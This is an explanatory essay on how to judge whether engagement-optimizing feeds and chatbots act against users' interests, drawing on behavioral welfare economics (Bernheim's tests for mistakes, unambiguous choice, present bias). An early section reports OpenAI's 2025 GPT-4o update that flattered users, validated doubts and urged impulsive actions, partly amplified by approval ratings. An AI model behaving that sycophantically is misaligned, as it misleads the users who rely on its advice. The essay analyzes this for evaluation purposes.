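# Measuring whether an optimizing AI system acts against its users' interests

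## What it means for a system to act against its users' interests

An optimizing system is software that adjusts what it shows or says to raise a measured target. Social media feeds, video recommenders and many chatbots are examples. The target is usually something a company can count, such as minutes spent, return visits, likes or approving ratings. Recorded use of this kind is called engagement. Researchers want to know whether raising the target also improves users' lives, and how to tell.

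Economists use the word "welfare" for how well a person's life goes for that person, but people have long disagreed about what it consists of. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, describe three families of answers: pleasure and the absence of pain, getting what one prefers, and having certain goods, such as nourishment, that are worth having whether or not one prefers them. Modern economics mostly works with preferences, while happiness surveys are closer to the pleasure account. This is one reason two honest studies of the same product can reach different conclusions.

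### How recorded behavior becomes a target

The social network X published the code that ranks its "For You" feed in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported. In the notes to an update that May, X (2026) describes the steps. The software collects recent posts from accounts the user follows and adds posts from the rest of the network. It drops duplicates, old posts and anything from accounts the user has blocked. A neural network then takes the user's past engagement and predicts, for each remaining post, the probability of fifteen different actions. The user might like the post, reply to it, click on it, linger over it or follow its author, and might also mute the author or report the post. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

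score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. If, to use invented weights, a like counted 1 and a report counted −20, a post with a 10 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a report would score 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10 and rank low. After some adjustments, for instance to keep one author from filling the feed, the system shows the posts with the highest scores.

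In this calculation, the network predicts a user's behavior from their past behavior. The negative weights matter, because a user annoyed enough to press a button pushes similar posts down. But none of the fifteen actions shows whether a reader was later glad to have spent the time.

Chatbots use their users' behavior differently. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains the models in ChatGPT. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely in future. The signals cover qualities including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, added a signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving some users the new version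 and others the old one, and those who tried the new version seemed to like it. The company launched the update even though a few expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off.

The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the cost of accuracy or good advice. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after finishing the rollout, and later described the decision to launch as "the wrong call". Its early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem and that user ratings had probably amplified it, so the episode does not isolate the effect of thumbs-up data on a model. OpenAI judged the model's behavior and did not measure how users' lives went during those days. User approval had favored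 the launch, but the company later decided that it should have given more weight to its testers' unease.

### Why anyone would trust behavior

X and OpenAI both relied on revealed preference, the old assumption that what people choose shows what is better for them. In the strict form that Bernheim and Taubinsky state, people always choose what is best for them, and trivial features of how the options are presented do not sway them. Their preferences are also complete (they can rank any two options) and transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C).

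The assumption that people choose what is best for them sounds naive when stated so baldly, but it is very useful. In a 2016 example from the economist Douglas Bernheim, a policy will lead a woman named Norma to eat a salad instead of a sandwich. Revealed preference lets an economist replace the question of whether she is better off, which looks like a matter of opinion, with the factual question of whether she would choose the salad over the sandwich. The same assumption lets economists estimate how a tax affects people's welfare from a few measurable statistics, such as how far purchases fall when the tax rises.

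There is also a moral case for deferring to people's own judgment. Bernheim argues that it is their life, and that only they have direct access to how it feels. On this view, an analyst should not overrule Norma merely because their tastes differ. The analyst needs a better reason, such as that Norma misunderstood what her options would lead to.

Platforms have a simpler motive for training algorithms on users' behavior. *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) points out that training an algorithm takes a large volume of data, which behavior supplies. Data on whether users benefited are scarce.

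Economists had largely settled on revealed preference before behavioral economics, the study of how people actually decide, took off in the 1980s and 1990s. Its findings upset that consensus by showing that people's choices shift systematically with features of the situation that, according to *Debiasing or regularisation?*, nobody could plausibly count as relevant to welfare. People also do things they would rather not do. For example, Morewedge and colleagues note that most smokers want to quit.

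A reflective preference is what a person wants after informed, unhurried consideration. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) uses the term "considered preferences" for nearly the same thing, the choices people would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. People do not always act on these preferences. For example, according to Morewedge and colleagues, Netflix users tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream the lowbrow shows that the algorithm recommends.

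A gap between the two kinds of preference gives an evaluator reason to look for harm, but it doesn't prove that there is any. Someone may sincerely value learning about climate science and still have the energy only for sports news after a day's work. Their watch list is therefore not necessarily a better guide to their interests than what they watch that evening.

### The host and the potato chips

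*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates the problem with the example of a party. A guest sits down beside a bowl of potato chips and eats nearly all of them before noticing. The host sees the bowl and has to decide whether to refill it. The guest may have loved the chips and want more, or may be silently hoping that the host will move the bowl, even though they would eat a second helping if it arrived. In the second case, a generous host who assumes that the guest wants more makes the guest worse off without any ill will. Taking the chips away from everyone would also be a mistake, and if the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been fine.

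A platform typically knows less about its content than a host knows about the food in a bowl of chips. It observes that people watched a video, but not what the video did for them. It also chooses from a very large and constantly growing supply, so it is more like a host who could engineer the chips to make guests eat as many as possible.

Kleinberg and colleagues turn the story into a formal model of a user with an impulsive side and a forward-looking side, and they assume that only the forward-looking side's preferences are the person's real ones. This assumption is contestable, because anyone who also values the pleasure of the next chip for its own sake will find less harm in the same evening.

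### Total harm, shortfall and harmful direction

People who say that a system is bad for its users may mean different things. Total harm means that users are worse off with the system than without it. Shortfall means that they are worse off than they would be under another feasible version. Harmful direction means that optimizing the system further for its target makes them worse off.

An invented example shows how these differ. A company runs a video app and can tune it more or less aggressively to increase viewing time. The last column gives the app's monthly value to one user, measured by what that user would pay for it on reflection. A minus sign means the user would pay to be rid of it.

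| Version | Minutes watched per day | Worth to the user per month |
|---|---|---|
| No app | 0 | $0 |
| Light tuning | 20 | $5 |
| Moderate tuning | 35 | $10 |
| Current version | 50 | $6 |
| Planned update | 65 | $3 |
| Extreme tuning | 80 | −$2 |

The current version leaves the user $6 a month better off than having no app, so the claim of total harm is false. The claim of shortfall is true because the company could offer moderate tuning, which is worth $4 more. The claim of harmful direction is also true because the planned update would cost the user $3.

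The answers depend on the starting point. Under light tuning there is already a shortfall, but more tuning would help. At 80 minutes there is even total harm, if the user keeps opening the app out of habit. Viewing time rises at every step down the table, so a company that measures only minutes will record an improvement each time. Kleinberg and colleagues derive a similar rise and fall in welfare from their model, for content that becomes more enjoyable as it becomes harder to put down.

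Much public argument about social media confuses total harm, shortfall and harmful direction. A company that shows that people would pay to keep its product has answered the charge of total harm, but not the charges of shortfall or harmful direction. Similarly, a critic who shows that the latest update made things worse has not shown that people should quit. Total harm is an argument for leaving the product, shortfall for redesigning it, and harmful direction for changing or relaxing the target.

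Each claim also has a weakness. To claim a shortfall, someone has to show that the better version is feasible at an acceptable cost. A claim of total harm depends on what people would do instead, which may well be to use another app. The table describes a single user, and an average over millions can hide large gains for some and losses for others.

None of the three claims depends on anyone's intent. The platform in Kleinberg and colleagues' model aims only for its users' well-being, yet it can still harm them. OpenAI described the effects of its April update as unintended. A firm might also set out to exploit its customers but sell them something that leaves them better off. Intent matters for blame and often for law, but an evaluator who wants to know how users fare can leave it aside.

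### What counts as evidence, and how to read it

The most plentiful evidence is people's choices, such as what they open, skip, cancel or pick when they have alternatives. A valuation is the payment a person demands to give up a product, or would make to have or remove it. Self-imposed limits, such as a screen-time cap set on Sunday for the coming week, show people restricting choices they expect to make later. Surveys measure reported well-being by asking people how happy, satisfied or anxious they are. Researchers can also observe influence on decisions by checking whether people who consulted a chatbot made different and worse decisions than people who did not.

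Economists do not give all of these equal weight. Bernheim, for example, bases welfare on people's choices and uses survey answers to help work out what people would choose if they were correctly informed.

All of this evidence requires a fair comparison. People who choose to quit Facebook differ from people who stay. They may be busier, lonelier, or already unhappy with their lives, and any of these could explain a later difference in mood. Random assignment removes this problem by letting chance decide who gets which treatment. The groups then start out alike on average, even in traits nobody measured, so a later difference too large to be due to chance must come from the treatment.

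Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, ran a randomized experiment with 19,857 Facebook users before the 2020 US election. They offered a random 27 percent of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. This design helps measure total harm because one group mostly goes without the product. To test for a shortfall, researchers would instead randomly assign people to different versions of the product. Allcott and colleagues also tried standard non-experimental methods on their own data, and the results differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions. Randomly assigned groups can still differ at the start, however. The six-week Facebook group began in a somewhat worse emotional state, and the researchers had to adjust for that.

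By the end, staying off Facebook had improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. When scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average. Researchers can use this unit to compare effects across surveys that use different questions and scales.

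An effect of 0.060 standard deviations is small. It would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52.4th. Allcott and colleagues calculated that, averaged over the three questions and a parallel experiment with Instagram, the change was as large as if 3.8 percent of people had said they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". They also cite a review of 419 trials in which psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioral therapy and mindfulness improved well-being by an average of 0.27 standard deviations, more than four times the Facebook effect. The study had enough participants to distinguish even this small effect from chance. The average could reflect a slight improvement for nearly everyone or a large one for a few people.

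## Deciding which choices count as evidence of a user's interests

Someone who opens a video app forty times a day makes forty choices, and an evaluator has to decide which of them are evidence of that person's interests. Counting them all would imply that the app does a great deal of good, while counting none would leave little to go on besides surveys and personal opinion. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bernheim, 2016) proposes that an analyst first pick out the decisions that deserve deference, called the welfare-relevant domain, and then use only those to judge what is better or worse for the person. These decisions don't all have to agree, because Bernheim has a separate rule for conflicts, under which one option is better than another only if people never choose the second when both are available. This makes the sorting easier, because the analyst can stop after excluding the choices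 that are demonstrably bad evidence, even if the rest still conflict.

### Judgments about ends and judgments about means

Bernheim's framework has two premises:

- **Premise A:** People are the best arbiters of their own well-being in their direct judgments, and also in their indirect judgments when these are correctly informed.
- **Premise B:** When people choose, they are trying to benefit themselves, and they take the option that they judge best for their well-being.

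A direct judgment is about something a person cares about for its own sake, and an indirect judgment is about something that leads to it. Suppose Norma can take one of two closed boxes, a red one containing apples or a yellow one containing pears. She once looked inside both, but now misremembers the yellow box as containing bananas. She prefers bananas to apples and apples to pears, so she takes the yellow box and gets the fruit she likes least. Her ranking of the fruit is a direct judgment and isn't mistaken, but her choice of box is an indirect judgment that went wrong because she misremembered what was inside. Someone choosing for Norma should respect her ranking and ignore her choice of box.

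Bernheim argues that behavioral economics has discredited many of people's indirect judgments, which are about the means to an end, but none of their direct judgments, which are about the ends themselves. When economists complain that people like something "too much", any error they have found is usually in how people judge the means.

Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, doubts that the distinction is so easy to draw. Hardly anyone wants apples for their own sake. People want a tasty or healthy snack, and perhaps they want the snack for the sake of a pleasant afternoon, so even a preference for apples could rest on an error. Bernheim answers that people who have eaten enough apples and pears know what eating them is like. This answer works well for fruit but less well for a feed, whose regular users may know exactly how scrolling feels and have no idea what it does to their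 sleep. Almost everything people do inside an app is a means to something else, so almost all of it is open to challenge. Under Premise A, however, the challenger has to show that the user was misinformed.

### Frames

A frame is a feature of the choice situation that affects what people choose but not how good the options are for them. Bernheim uses C(X, f) for the choices an analyst would like to know, meaning what a person picks from the set of options X under frame f. For instance, suppose Norman has to order lunch a week ahead. He may order a salad if asked at 1 p.m., just after eating, and a sandwich if asked at 4 p.m., when he is hungry. The menu X is the same in both cases, and only the frame f, the time he is asked, has changed.

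Similarly, suppose a video app user watches another episode when a countdown starts it automatically, but stops when there is no countdown. The conflict alone doesn't show which choice is the better guide to the user's interests. Asking the user to choose between the two versions of the app doesn't settle it either. Bernheim points out that this only adds a third choice, made in a third frame, and that two of the three choices can agree without the other being wrong.

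It can also be unclear what belongs in the frame, since Norman might care about when he orders as well as what he eats. Bernheim's working rule is to treat the conditions under which people choose as part of the frame and, when in doubt, to ask them what they care about. This rule is hard to apply to chatbots, because a warm, chatty tone is part of the frame when the chatbot is selling insurance but part of the product when a lonely person has come for conversation.

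### A test for mistakes

Many economists define a mistake as a choice that goes against a person's true preferences. But they infer those preferences from the person's choices, leaving out the mistaken ones, so they would need to know the preferences already to tell which choices to leave out. Bernheim also suspects that true preferences, in the sense of a complete ranking stored in the head, do not exist. On this view, people weigh the different parts of their experience only when they have to decide, and they may weigh them differently on different occasions.

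Still, some mistakes are hard to deny. American visitors to London get hurt because they look left before stepping into the road, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. Anyone who pulls one of them out of the path of a bus can expect thanks. But we can't identify mistakes by whether a choice seems obviously stupid, because people say the same of choices they merely dislike.

Bernheim's test has two parts, and a choice must meet both to count as a mistake:

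1. The person chose on a picture of the options and their results that conflicts with the information available to them. Bernheim calls this characterization failure.
2. The person would choose a different available option in a setting where that failure is absent.

The pedestrian meets both parts, because he thought it was safe to cross and he waits once he looks both ways. Norma meets the first part because she was wrong about the yellow box. Whether she meets the second depends on what she does after looking inside again. If she preferred pears to apples, she would keep the yellow box, and her original choice would have been right for the wrong reason.

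Neither part of the test refers to true preferences, so the test avoids the circularity. The analyst compares a belief with the facts and then observes another choice. This doesn't require a full theory of what went wrong. The analyst needs to know that Norma forgot about the pears and would have taken the red box if she had remembered, but doesn't need to know that she was expecting bananas.

Requiring a second choice also guards against a common argument in debates about technology. Bernheim imagines an economist who notices that Norman never orders salad and claims that he really prefers it but habit stops him from ordering it. If Norman would not order salad in any setting, we have no reason to believe the economist. Similarly, a critic who says an app's users are hooked has to describe some setting in which they would choose differently.

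### Why regret is weak evidence

Suppose Norma opens the yellow box, finds the pears and says, "I really wish I had picked the red box." Her regret doesn't show that she misunderstood anything, because she may have known about the pears and wanted one at the time. Treating her regret as proof of a mistake favors her later view over her earlier one, and Bernheim sees no reason to do that automatically.

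If instead she says, "I thought there were bananas!" and adds that she would otherwise have picked the red box, her statement is evidence for both parts of the test, that she held a false belief and that her choice depended on it. An analyst can get better evidence by asking her what is in the boxes before she chooses, and can pay her for a correct answer to give her a reason to take the question seriously.

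In surveys of app users, regret is also a good reason to look for a misunderstanding, but it doesn't show that there was one. Someone who says "I wish I hadn't spent the evening on this" may have enjoyed the evening and regretted it only when tired the next morning. But if they say "I thought I had been on for ten minutes", they are making a factual claim, which a researcher can check against the app's records.

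### Valuing the same thing twice

Bernheim describes a way to put a dollar figure on a misunderstanding. Someone offers Norman two assets. Asset A is $10 invested for 15 days at 6 percent a day, compounded daily. Asset B is a promise of $24 in 15 days. They are practically the same thing:

$10 × 1.06¹⁵ ≈ $23.97

If Norman understands compound interest and cares only about the money, he should be willing to pay the same for both assets. If he forgets that interest earns interest, he will count on 60 cents a day for 15 days and expect asset A to pay only $19.

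Suppose he would pay up to $20 for asset B but only $16 for asset A (both prices are invented), and a test shows that he doesn't understand compounding, so his valuation of B is the one to trust. He is right to buy A when it costs less than $16 and right to refuse it when it costs more than $20, but between those prices he refuses it when he should buy it. At $18 he turns down something worth $20 to him and loses $2, and at just over $16 he loses almost $4. The most he can lose in this purchase because of the misunderstanding is therefore the difference between his two valuations.

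His expected loss depends on the prices he faces. If every price from $10 to $30 is equally likely, a price has a 4/20 chance of falling in the $4 gap, and the average loss when it does is $2, so his expected loss is 40 cents. An $8 gap doubles both the chance and the average loss, which raises the expected loss to $1.60. When prices are evenly spread, the expected loss grows with the square of the gap.

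### What the method found in financial education

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2021), in *Evaluating Deliberative Competence*, used paired valuations to test whether lessons on compound interest help people. They ran two experiments with online workers, one with 504 participants and the other with 401. Each participant valued ten future payments twice, once with the amount and date stated plainly, such as $20 in 72 days, and once with only the sum invested and the daily interest rate, so that the participant had to work out the amount. The researchers shuffled the tasks and did not tell participants that the tasks came in matching pairs.

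In the first experiment, some participants watched a video lesson about compound interest, while a control group watched one about index funds. In the second, the lesson also included practice problems with automated feedback, and the control group had a similar lesson on diversification.

| | Video only: control → lesson | Video with practice: control → lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on a compound-interest test | 39% → 68% | 37% → 69% |
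| Value placed on a future dollar described through interest | 59¢ → 73¢ | 60¢ → 75¢ |
| Average gap between paired valuations, per future dollar | 24.4¢ → 22.9¢ | 25.7¢ → 18.6¢ |

The video alone and the version with practice worked equally well by the usual measures. Both increased people's knowledge and the value they put on investments that people tend to undervalue. But the version with practice reduced the gap by about 28 percent, while the video alone did not reduce it by a statistically significant amount.

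The explanation is that about 60 percent of the control groups undervalued compound interest, while the rest judged it correctly or overvalued it. The video alone raised everyone's valuations, which helped some participants and harmed others. With practice and feedback, valuations rose only among those who had undervalued compound interest.

Ambuehl and colleagues also split the first video into two versions. The one with only the teaching raised test scores but barely moved valuations. The one with the salesmanship, including a remark about compound interest attributed to Einstein, raised valuations to 78 cents but taught people much less. It still narrowed the average gap to 19.8 cents. Most people had started too low, so a push upward could bring many of them nearer the right answer without their understanding why.

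The results depend on the plain description being a fair benchmark. Participants in the control groups valued a plainly described dollar, due in 72 days, at only about 70 cents, so impatience or doubt about getting paid may have distorted those answers too. Ambuehl and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, such distortions multiply all the measured losses by roughly the same factor, so the ranking of two lessons is still correct even if the dollar amounts are wrong. They also found that the lesson with practice raised the plain valuations by 7 to 8 cents, which a lesson that only corrected people's arithmetic should not have done. The improvement remained after they adjusted for this change.

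### A gap is not yet a mistake

Without the test of Norman's grasp of compounding, his two prices would show only that his choices depend on the frame. Bernheim makes this complaint about a well-known 2009 study of sales taxes by Chetty, Looney and Kroft. They found that shoppers buy less when the shelf price includes the tax than when the store adds it at the register, and they treated the purchases made with tax-inclusive prices as the sound ones. Bernheim objects that the mistake this attributes to shoppers is "essentially asserted and not proven." A price tag that shows the tax may also make shoppers think about handing money to the government, which could put them off without correcting any error. When the researchers surveyed shoppers leaving the store, most knew about the tax. They may still have failed to think of it at the shelf, but that needs evidence.

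A study of a chatbot that sells things could easily have the same flaw. In an invented example, people will pay up to $60 for a year of phone-screen insurance after a chatbot's pitch. They will pay up to $35 after a plain description with the same terms, including the fact that 6 in 100 customers make a claim each year. If the valuation after the plain description is the right one, a person who buys at $50 after the pitch loses $15, and the most that person could lose at any price is $25.

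The gap might have an innocent explanation, though. The chatbot may have explained the policy better, or reminded people how much they hate worrying about their phones. So the researcher asks both groups how many customers in 100 make a claim. Suppose people who heard the pitch answer 30 and people who read the plain description answer 7. The researcher then gives the first group the correct figure again, makes sure they have understood it, and asks for a new valuation. If their valuation drops to about $35, the misunderstanding explains the gap. If it stays at $60, the false belief made no difference, and the purchase still counts as evidence of what is good for the buyer.

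The financial experiment could show each person both descriptions because few people would notice that they matched. A person who has just heard a sales pitch will remember it, so the researcher would have to use similar but not identical policies, or randomly assign each person one of the two descriptions. Random assignment would reveal only the average gap, though, not how far the pitch misled each person.

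When a decision is too complicated for a plain description, Bernheim suggests using a neutral adviser. In one example, Norman knows nothing about finance and saves nothing for retirement. Advertisements showing happy retirees on cruise ships would get him to save 10 percent of his income, although they contain no useful information. After an adviser explains the consequences without recommending anything, he chooses to save 8 percent, but if his only options are zero and 10, he chooses 10. The advertisements therefore leave him better off than he would be without them. A chatbot's sales pitch could likewise benefit a buyer despite containing no useful information, and an evaluator who objects only to how the chatbot persuades would miss that benefit.

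### Choices made inside an app

For an app, as for the boxes of fruit, an evaluator needs a check on what the user believed and a second choice made without the error. These are some candidates:

| Possible error | Check on the belief | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| How long a session lasted | Ask for an estimate and compare it with the app's log | The same session with the elapsed time on screen |
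| Who paid for a recommendation | Ask whether anyone paid for it | The same recommendation with the sponsor clearly named |
| What a chatbot is or does | Ask, for example, whether a human being reads the conversation | The same offer once the user knows the answer |

A user who guesses they watched for 15 minutes when the log shows 50 has misjudged the time. If the same user still watches for 50 minutes with a clock in view, the misjudgment did no harm. If they leave earlier, the misjudgment may have kept them watching, but the clock may also have made them feel pressured to leave. One way to check is to show the clock to people whose estimates were already accurate. If they also leave earlier, the clock is affecting them in some way other than correcting a misjudgment.

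Bernheim's definition of characterization failure may not cover every case of hidden sponsorship. If the app displayed a label and the user overlooked it, the user's understanding conflicted with available information, and the definition fits. If the company never disclosed the payment, the user may have reasoned well from the available information, so the definition may not fit. An evaluator can still exclude the choice under Premise A, which covers only correctly informed judgments, but should state that this is the reason.

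Bernheim excludes some choices made by people addicted to drugs because research shows that addictive substances disrupt a brain system that learns which cues predict rewards, so that it exaggerates the connection. Bernheim calls this a narrow foundation and does not extend it to everyone who breaks a resolution. Extending it to feeds would require comparable evidence about feeds. It would not be enough to call the app addictive, or to show that people use it for long hours, that an evaluator has a low opinion of the videos, or that engineers designed the feed to be hard to leave.

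### Looser standards

Under Sunstein's more relaxed rule, outsiders should presume that people who are adequately informed and sufficiently free of behavioral biases are the best judges of what will promote their own well-being. To apply it, Sunstein would look at what people choose when they are informed, when they choose actively instead of accepting a default, when they are free of biases such as unrealistic optimism, and when they are paying attention to everything that matters. For autoplay, that could mean giving more weight to users who switched it on themselves than to those who never touched the setting. A regulator may set aside an informed choice if it leads to a life that is bad on any reasonable account, though Sunstein thinks that the range of good lives is wide and that this should rarely happen.

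Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, try to identify the choice people would make after carefully considering all the information available at the time. They propose giving a small random sample of users new suggestions and new ways of framing a decision. People who stick to their choice have presumably thought it through. Ludwig and colleagues call this test imperfect. For example, a user who wrongly believes that a shopping chatbot has no stake in the sale may stick to a purchase through any number of rewordings if none of them addresses that belief.

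The looser rules matter most for someone who scrolls until two in the morning while knowing the time, how tired they will be the next day and who profits. Sunstein could discount that choice as present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to the immediate moment. Bernheim's test keeps the choice in the welfare-relevant domain because the person has misunderstood nothing. It also keeps the midnight limit that the same person set on Sunday, which conflicts with the choice to keep scrolling.

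## Reaching a verdict when the accepted choices conflict

Someone might set a midnight limit on Sunday and then choose to scroll past it on Wednesday. An evaluator who accepts both choices could side with one, average them, or admit that the evidence doesn't settle which should count. Bernheim recommends the last option, but only for the comparisons on which a person's choices conflict.

### Unambiguous choice

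Bernheim and Rangel, in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed this rule as a generalization of revealed preference. The notation x P* y means that x is unambiguously better than y:

x P* y if and only if the person never chooses y in an accepted decision where x is available

Suppose Norma always chooses an apple over any other fruit, and chooses an orange only when she can't have anything else. Her choice between a pear and a banana depends on the frame. Replacing her orange with any other fruit makes her better off, but the rule gives no verdict on replacing her pear with a banana.

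Bernheim proves that only this rule meets three requirements. First, the ranking must contain no cycles. Second, if a person never chooses y when x is available, x must rank above y. Third, no option the person chose in an accepted decision may rank below another option on that menu, because the analyst has already excluded every choice that could be shown to be a mistake. The second requirement means the ranking must include every P* comparison, and the third rules out any others. P* also has no cycles, because if apples ranked above pears, pears above bananas and bananas above apples, a person offered all three could never choose any of them.

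The third requirement rules out majority voting. If a user picks one feed in nine accepted frames and another feed in the tenth, a majority rule treats the tenth choice as an error without evidence that it was one. But the requirement's reliability depends on how thorough the search for mistakes is, because a mistake that nobody has proved counts as much as a sound choice.

### A range of values

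The same reasoning works for money. In Bernheim's example, a person would accept various amounts between $3 and $5 for an object, depending on the frame. Owning it is therefore worth at least $3 and at most $5 to them. Selling it for $2 would be a loss and selling it for $6 a gain, but there is no verdict on selling it for $4.

More generally, let v(f) be the value a person places on a change under frame f. Across all the accepted frames:

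lowest value = min v(f)  
highest value = max v(f)

A change that costs the person less than the lowest value makes them better off, and one that costs more than the highest value makes them worse off. If the cost falls between the two, the effect is ambiguous. If every frame gives the same value, the ambiguous range disappears and the analysis becomes ordinary cost-benefit accounting.

### One user and two feeds

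Suppose a user on a settings page would pay $2 a month to switch from an engaging feed to a calmer one, but late at night in the app would pay $1 a month to keep the engaging one. Relative to the engaging feed, the calmer feed is therefore worth $2 a month in the first frame and −$1 in the second.

If both choices count, the evaluator can't say whether a free switch to the calmer feed would help the user. The evaluator can still conclude that the user would be worse off paying $3 for that feed, and better off accepting it along with a $2 discount on something else.

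Now suppose the evaluator asks the user, late at night, how long the engaging feed usually keeps them up. The user says 15 minutes, but the usage log, which the user can open at any time, shows an average of 70. After seeing the log, at the same hour, the user would pay 50 cents for the calmer feed. The original night-time choice then meets both parts of the test for mistakes, because the user had a false belief about the options and chooses differently once it is corrected.

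| Choices the evaluator accepts | Monthly value of the calmer feed | Verdict on a free switch |
|---|---|---|
| Settings page and original night-time choice | −$1 to $2 | None |
| Settings page only | $2 | Calmer feed is better |
| Settings page and corrected night-time choice | $0.50 to $2 | Calmer feed is better |
| Original night-time choice only | −$1 | Engaging feed is better |

The third row is the fairest reading of these facts. Being up late is not an error, so the evaluator should replace the misinformed night-time choice with an informed one instead of ignoring night-time choices altogether. The last row would apply if the settings page had misled the user, for example by implying that the calmer feed included all their friends' posts when it dropped half of them.

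### Why more frames mean fewer verdicts

The only condition for a ranking under P* is that no accepted choice contradicts it, so accepting more choices can never create a ranking. Each added frame either widens the range of values or leaves it unchanged. Conversely, Bernheim notes that the range narrows when an analyst has grounds to exclude frames.

The definition has a worrying implication for optimizing systems, though this is an inference and not something Bernheim argues. A company accused of a shortfall can defend itself with a single accepted frame in which the user picks the engaging feed. The company also designs most of the screens on which users choose, and it can test thousands of them. If the user picks the calmer feed on 99 screens and the engaging one on the hundredth, the rule no longer supports a finding of harm.

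In principle, the rule does not favor companies, because one contrary choice also blocks a finding that the engaging feed is better. A critic could therefore defeat a company's claim that its feed is better with a single well-designed screen. But in practice, an inconclusive evaluation usually leaves the product as it is.

The size of the contrary valuation matters too. If the hundredth screen leads the user to value the engaging feed one cent more than the calmer one, the range runs from −$0.01 to $2. An evaluator who reports only "no verdict" omits the useful finding that switching could gain the user $2 and would cost them at most a cent. To make the range uninformative, the company would have to induce a large contrary valuation. It would also have to do so in many people, because P* applies to one person at a time and a screen that sways a tenth of users doesn't change the verdicts for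 the rest.

Even a sharp conflict between frames sometimes makes little difference. Bernheim describes a study of default contributions to 401(k) plans, which are American workplace pensions. Workers behaved as if changing the default were a huge burden, while most theories of why they stuck with it imply that the burden would look tiny in some other frame. Yet the best default depended surprisingly little on which frame the researchers accepted, because only workers who change their contribution bear the burden, and it tended to be small for them. This doesn't help with a feed when the frames disagree about the value of the feed itself, because that value affects everyone who uses it.

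So the verdict often depends on which choices the evaluator can exclude. *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, by the economist Robert Sugden, quotes Bernheim's *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021) as granting that P* is often "not usefully discerning" unless the analyst narrows the accepted choices. Bernheim advises analysts who want sharper conclusions to look for more facts about how people chose.

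### How many mistakes the checks miss

*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) tested how well researchers can identify the choices they should exclude. The paper calls a choice improvable if a planner with the same information and goals, but perfect calculation, would choose differently. Improvable choices include more than mistakes, because a mental shortcut can be worth taking for the effort it saves and still lead to an improvable choice.

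In the main experiment, 999 online participants chose between pairs of bags of colored tickets. Some tasks involved lotteries. In others, every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, which participants had to work out from a formula, so one bag was worth more than the other. Some participants filled in a table before each choice, stating the odds and payment for each color. In the tasks without risk, they chose the less valuable bag 11 percent of the time. About a quarter of those errors came from people who had filled in the table perfectly.

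One likely reason is that they didn't trust their own arithmetic. When only one of the two bags required a calculation, participants who filled in the table correctly but chose wrongly picked the bag that didn't require one 68 percent of the time. An evaluator who asks app users factual questions could also miss this kind of error, because a user can know every fact about two feeds and still fail to combine those facts.

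Missed errors are especially harmful under P* because each one can block a verdict. Suppose an app induces five mistaken choices of the engaging feed, and the check has an independent one-in-four chance of missing each. The chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76 percent. The miss rate for feeds could be quite different, but the chance of missing at least one error rises with every extra frame in which the app induces a mistake.

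Bernheim and colleagues also tried two broader methods, which contradicted each other. The first was to distrust choices that people made with low confidence. Participants with confidence below 50 out of 100 took the safer option 43 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the others, which suggests that taking the gamble was the error. The second was to look for the same pattern in the tasks without risk, where it had to be an error. This method suggests that avoiding the gamble was the error.

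Neither method worked well. People often reported low confidence because a gamble might turn out badly or because they were nearly indifferent. The matching pattern mostly disappeared among participants who understood that the second kind of task involved no risk. So if a user says at midnight, "I'm not sure about this," an evaluator doesn't have enough reason to discard the choice.

The researchers worry more about wrongly excluding a sound choice than about failing to exclude a bad one, because governments may use exclusions to justify overruling people. That priority is sensible for a regulator, but it will leave some real harms without a verdict.

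### The long-run self as judge

A popular alternative is to let the person's long-run self decide. It comes from a standard model of present bias, in which people discount everything after the present by an extra factor, β, on top of an ordinary discount factor, δ:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …)

Here u₀ is how good the present is, and u₁, u₂ and so on are how good later periods are. Suppose an evening of scrolling adds 10 to tonight and takes 15 from tomorrow, with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. Tonight the user values the evening at 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 and scrolls. When the user plans on Sunday for Wednesday, both effects are in the future, so β halves both. The value is then 5 − 7.5 = −2.5, and the user plans not to scroll. The long-run criterion leaves out β and gives 10 − 15 = −5.

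The best argument for this criterion is that the user favors scrolling only when the pleasure is immediate, and on any earlier day would plan not to scroll. The criterion also gives a verdict in cases where P* often would not, and it fits the widespread medical view that addiction harms people even though they keep choosing the drug.

Bernheim replies that the equation doesn't show which self is right. Perhaps happiness comes from living in the moment, and people overthink when they plan. Many cultures admire living in the moment, and people near death tend to regret working too much. Bernheim wonders whether economists who favor the long-run view are successful workaholics who think everyone should be more like them. The comparison with addiction doesn't settle the question either, because the evidence for it concerns drugs.

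Bernheim and colleagues add that it is unclear how anyone could prove that a person who understands the consequences of a choice weighs them wrongly. A critic of late-night scrolling can still ask whether users underestimate how tired they will be. If they don't, the long-run criterion rests on a value judgment, and an evaluator who uses it should say so.
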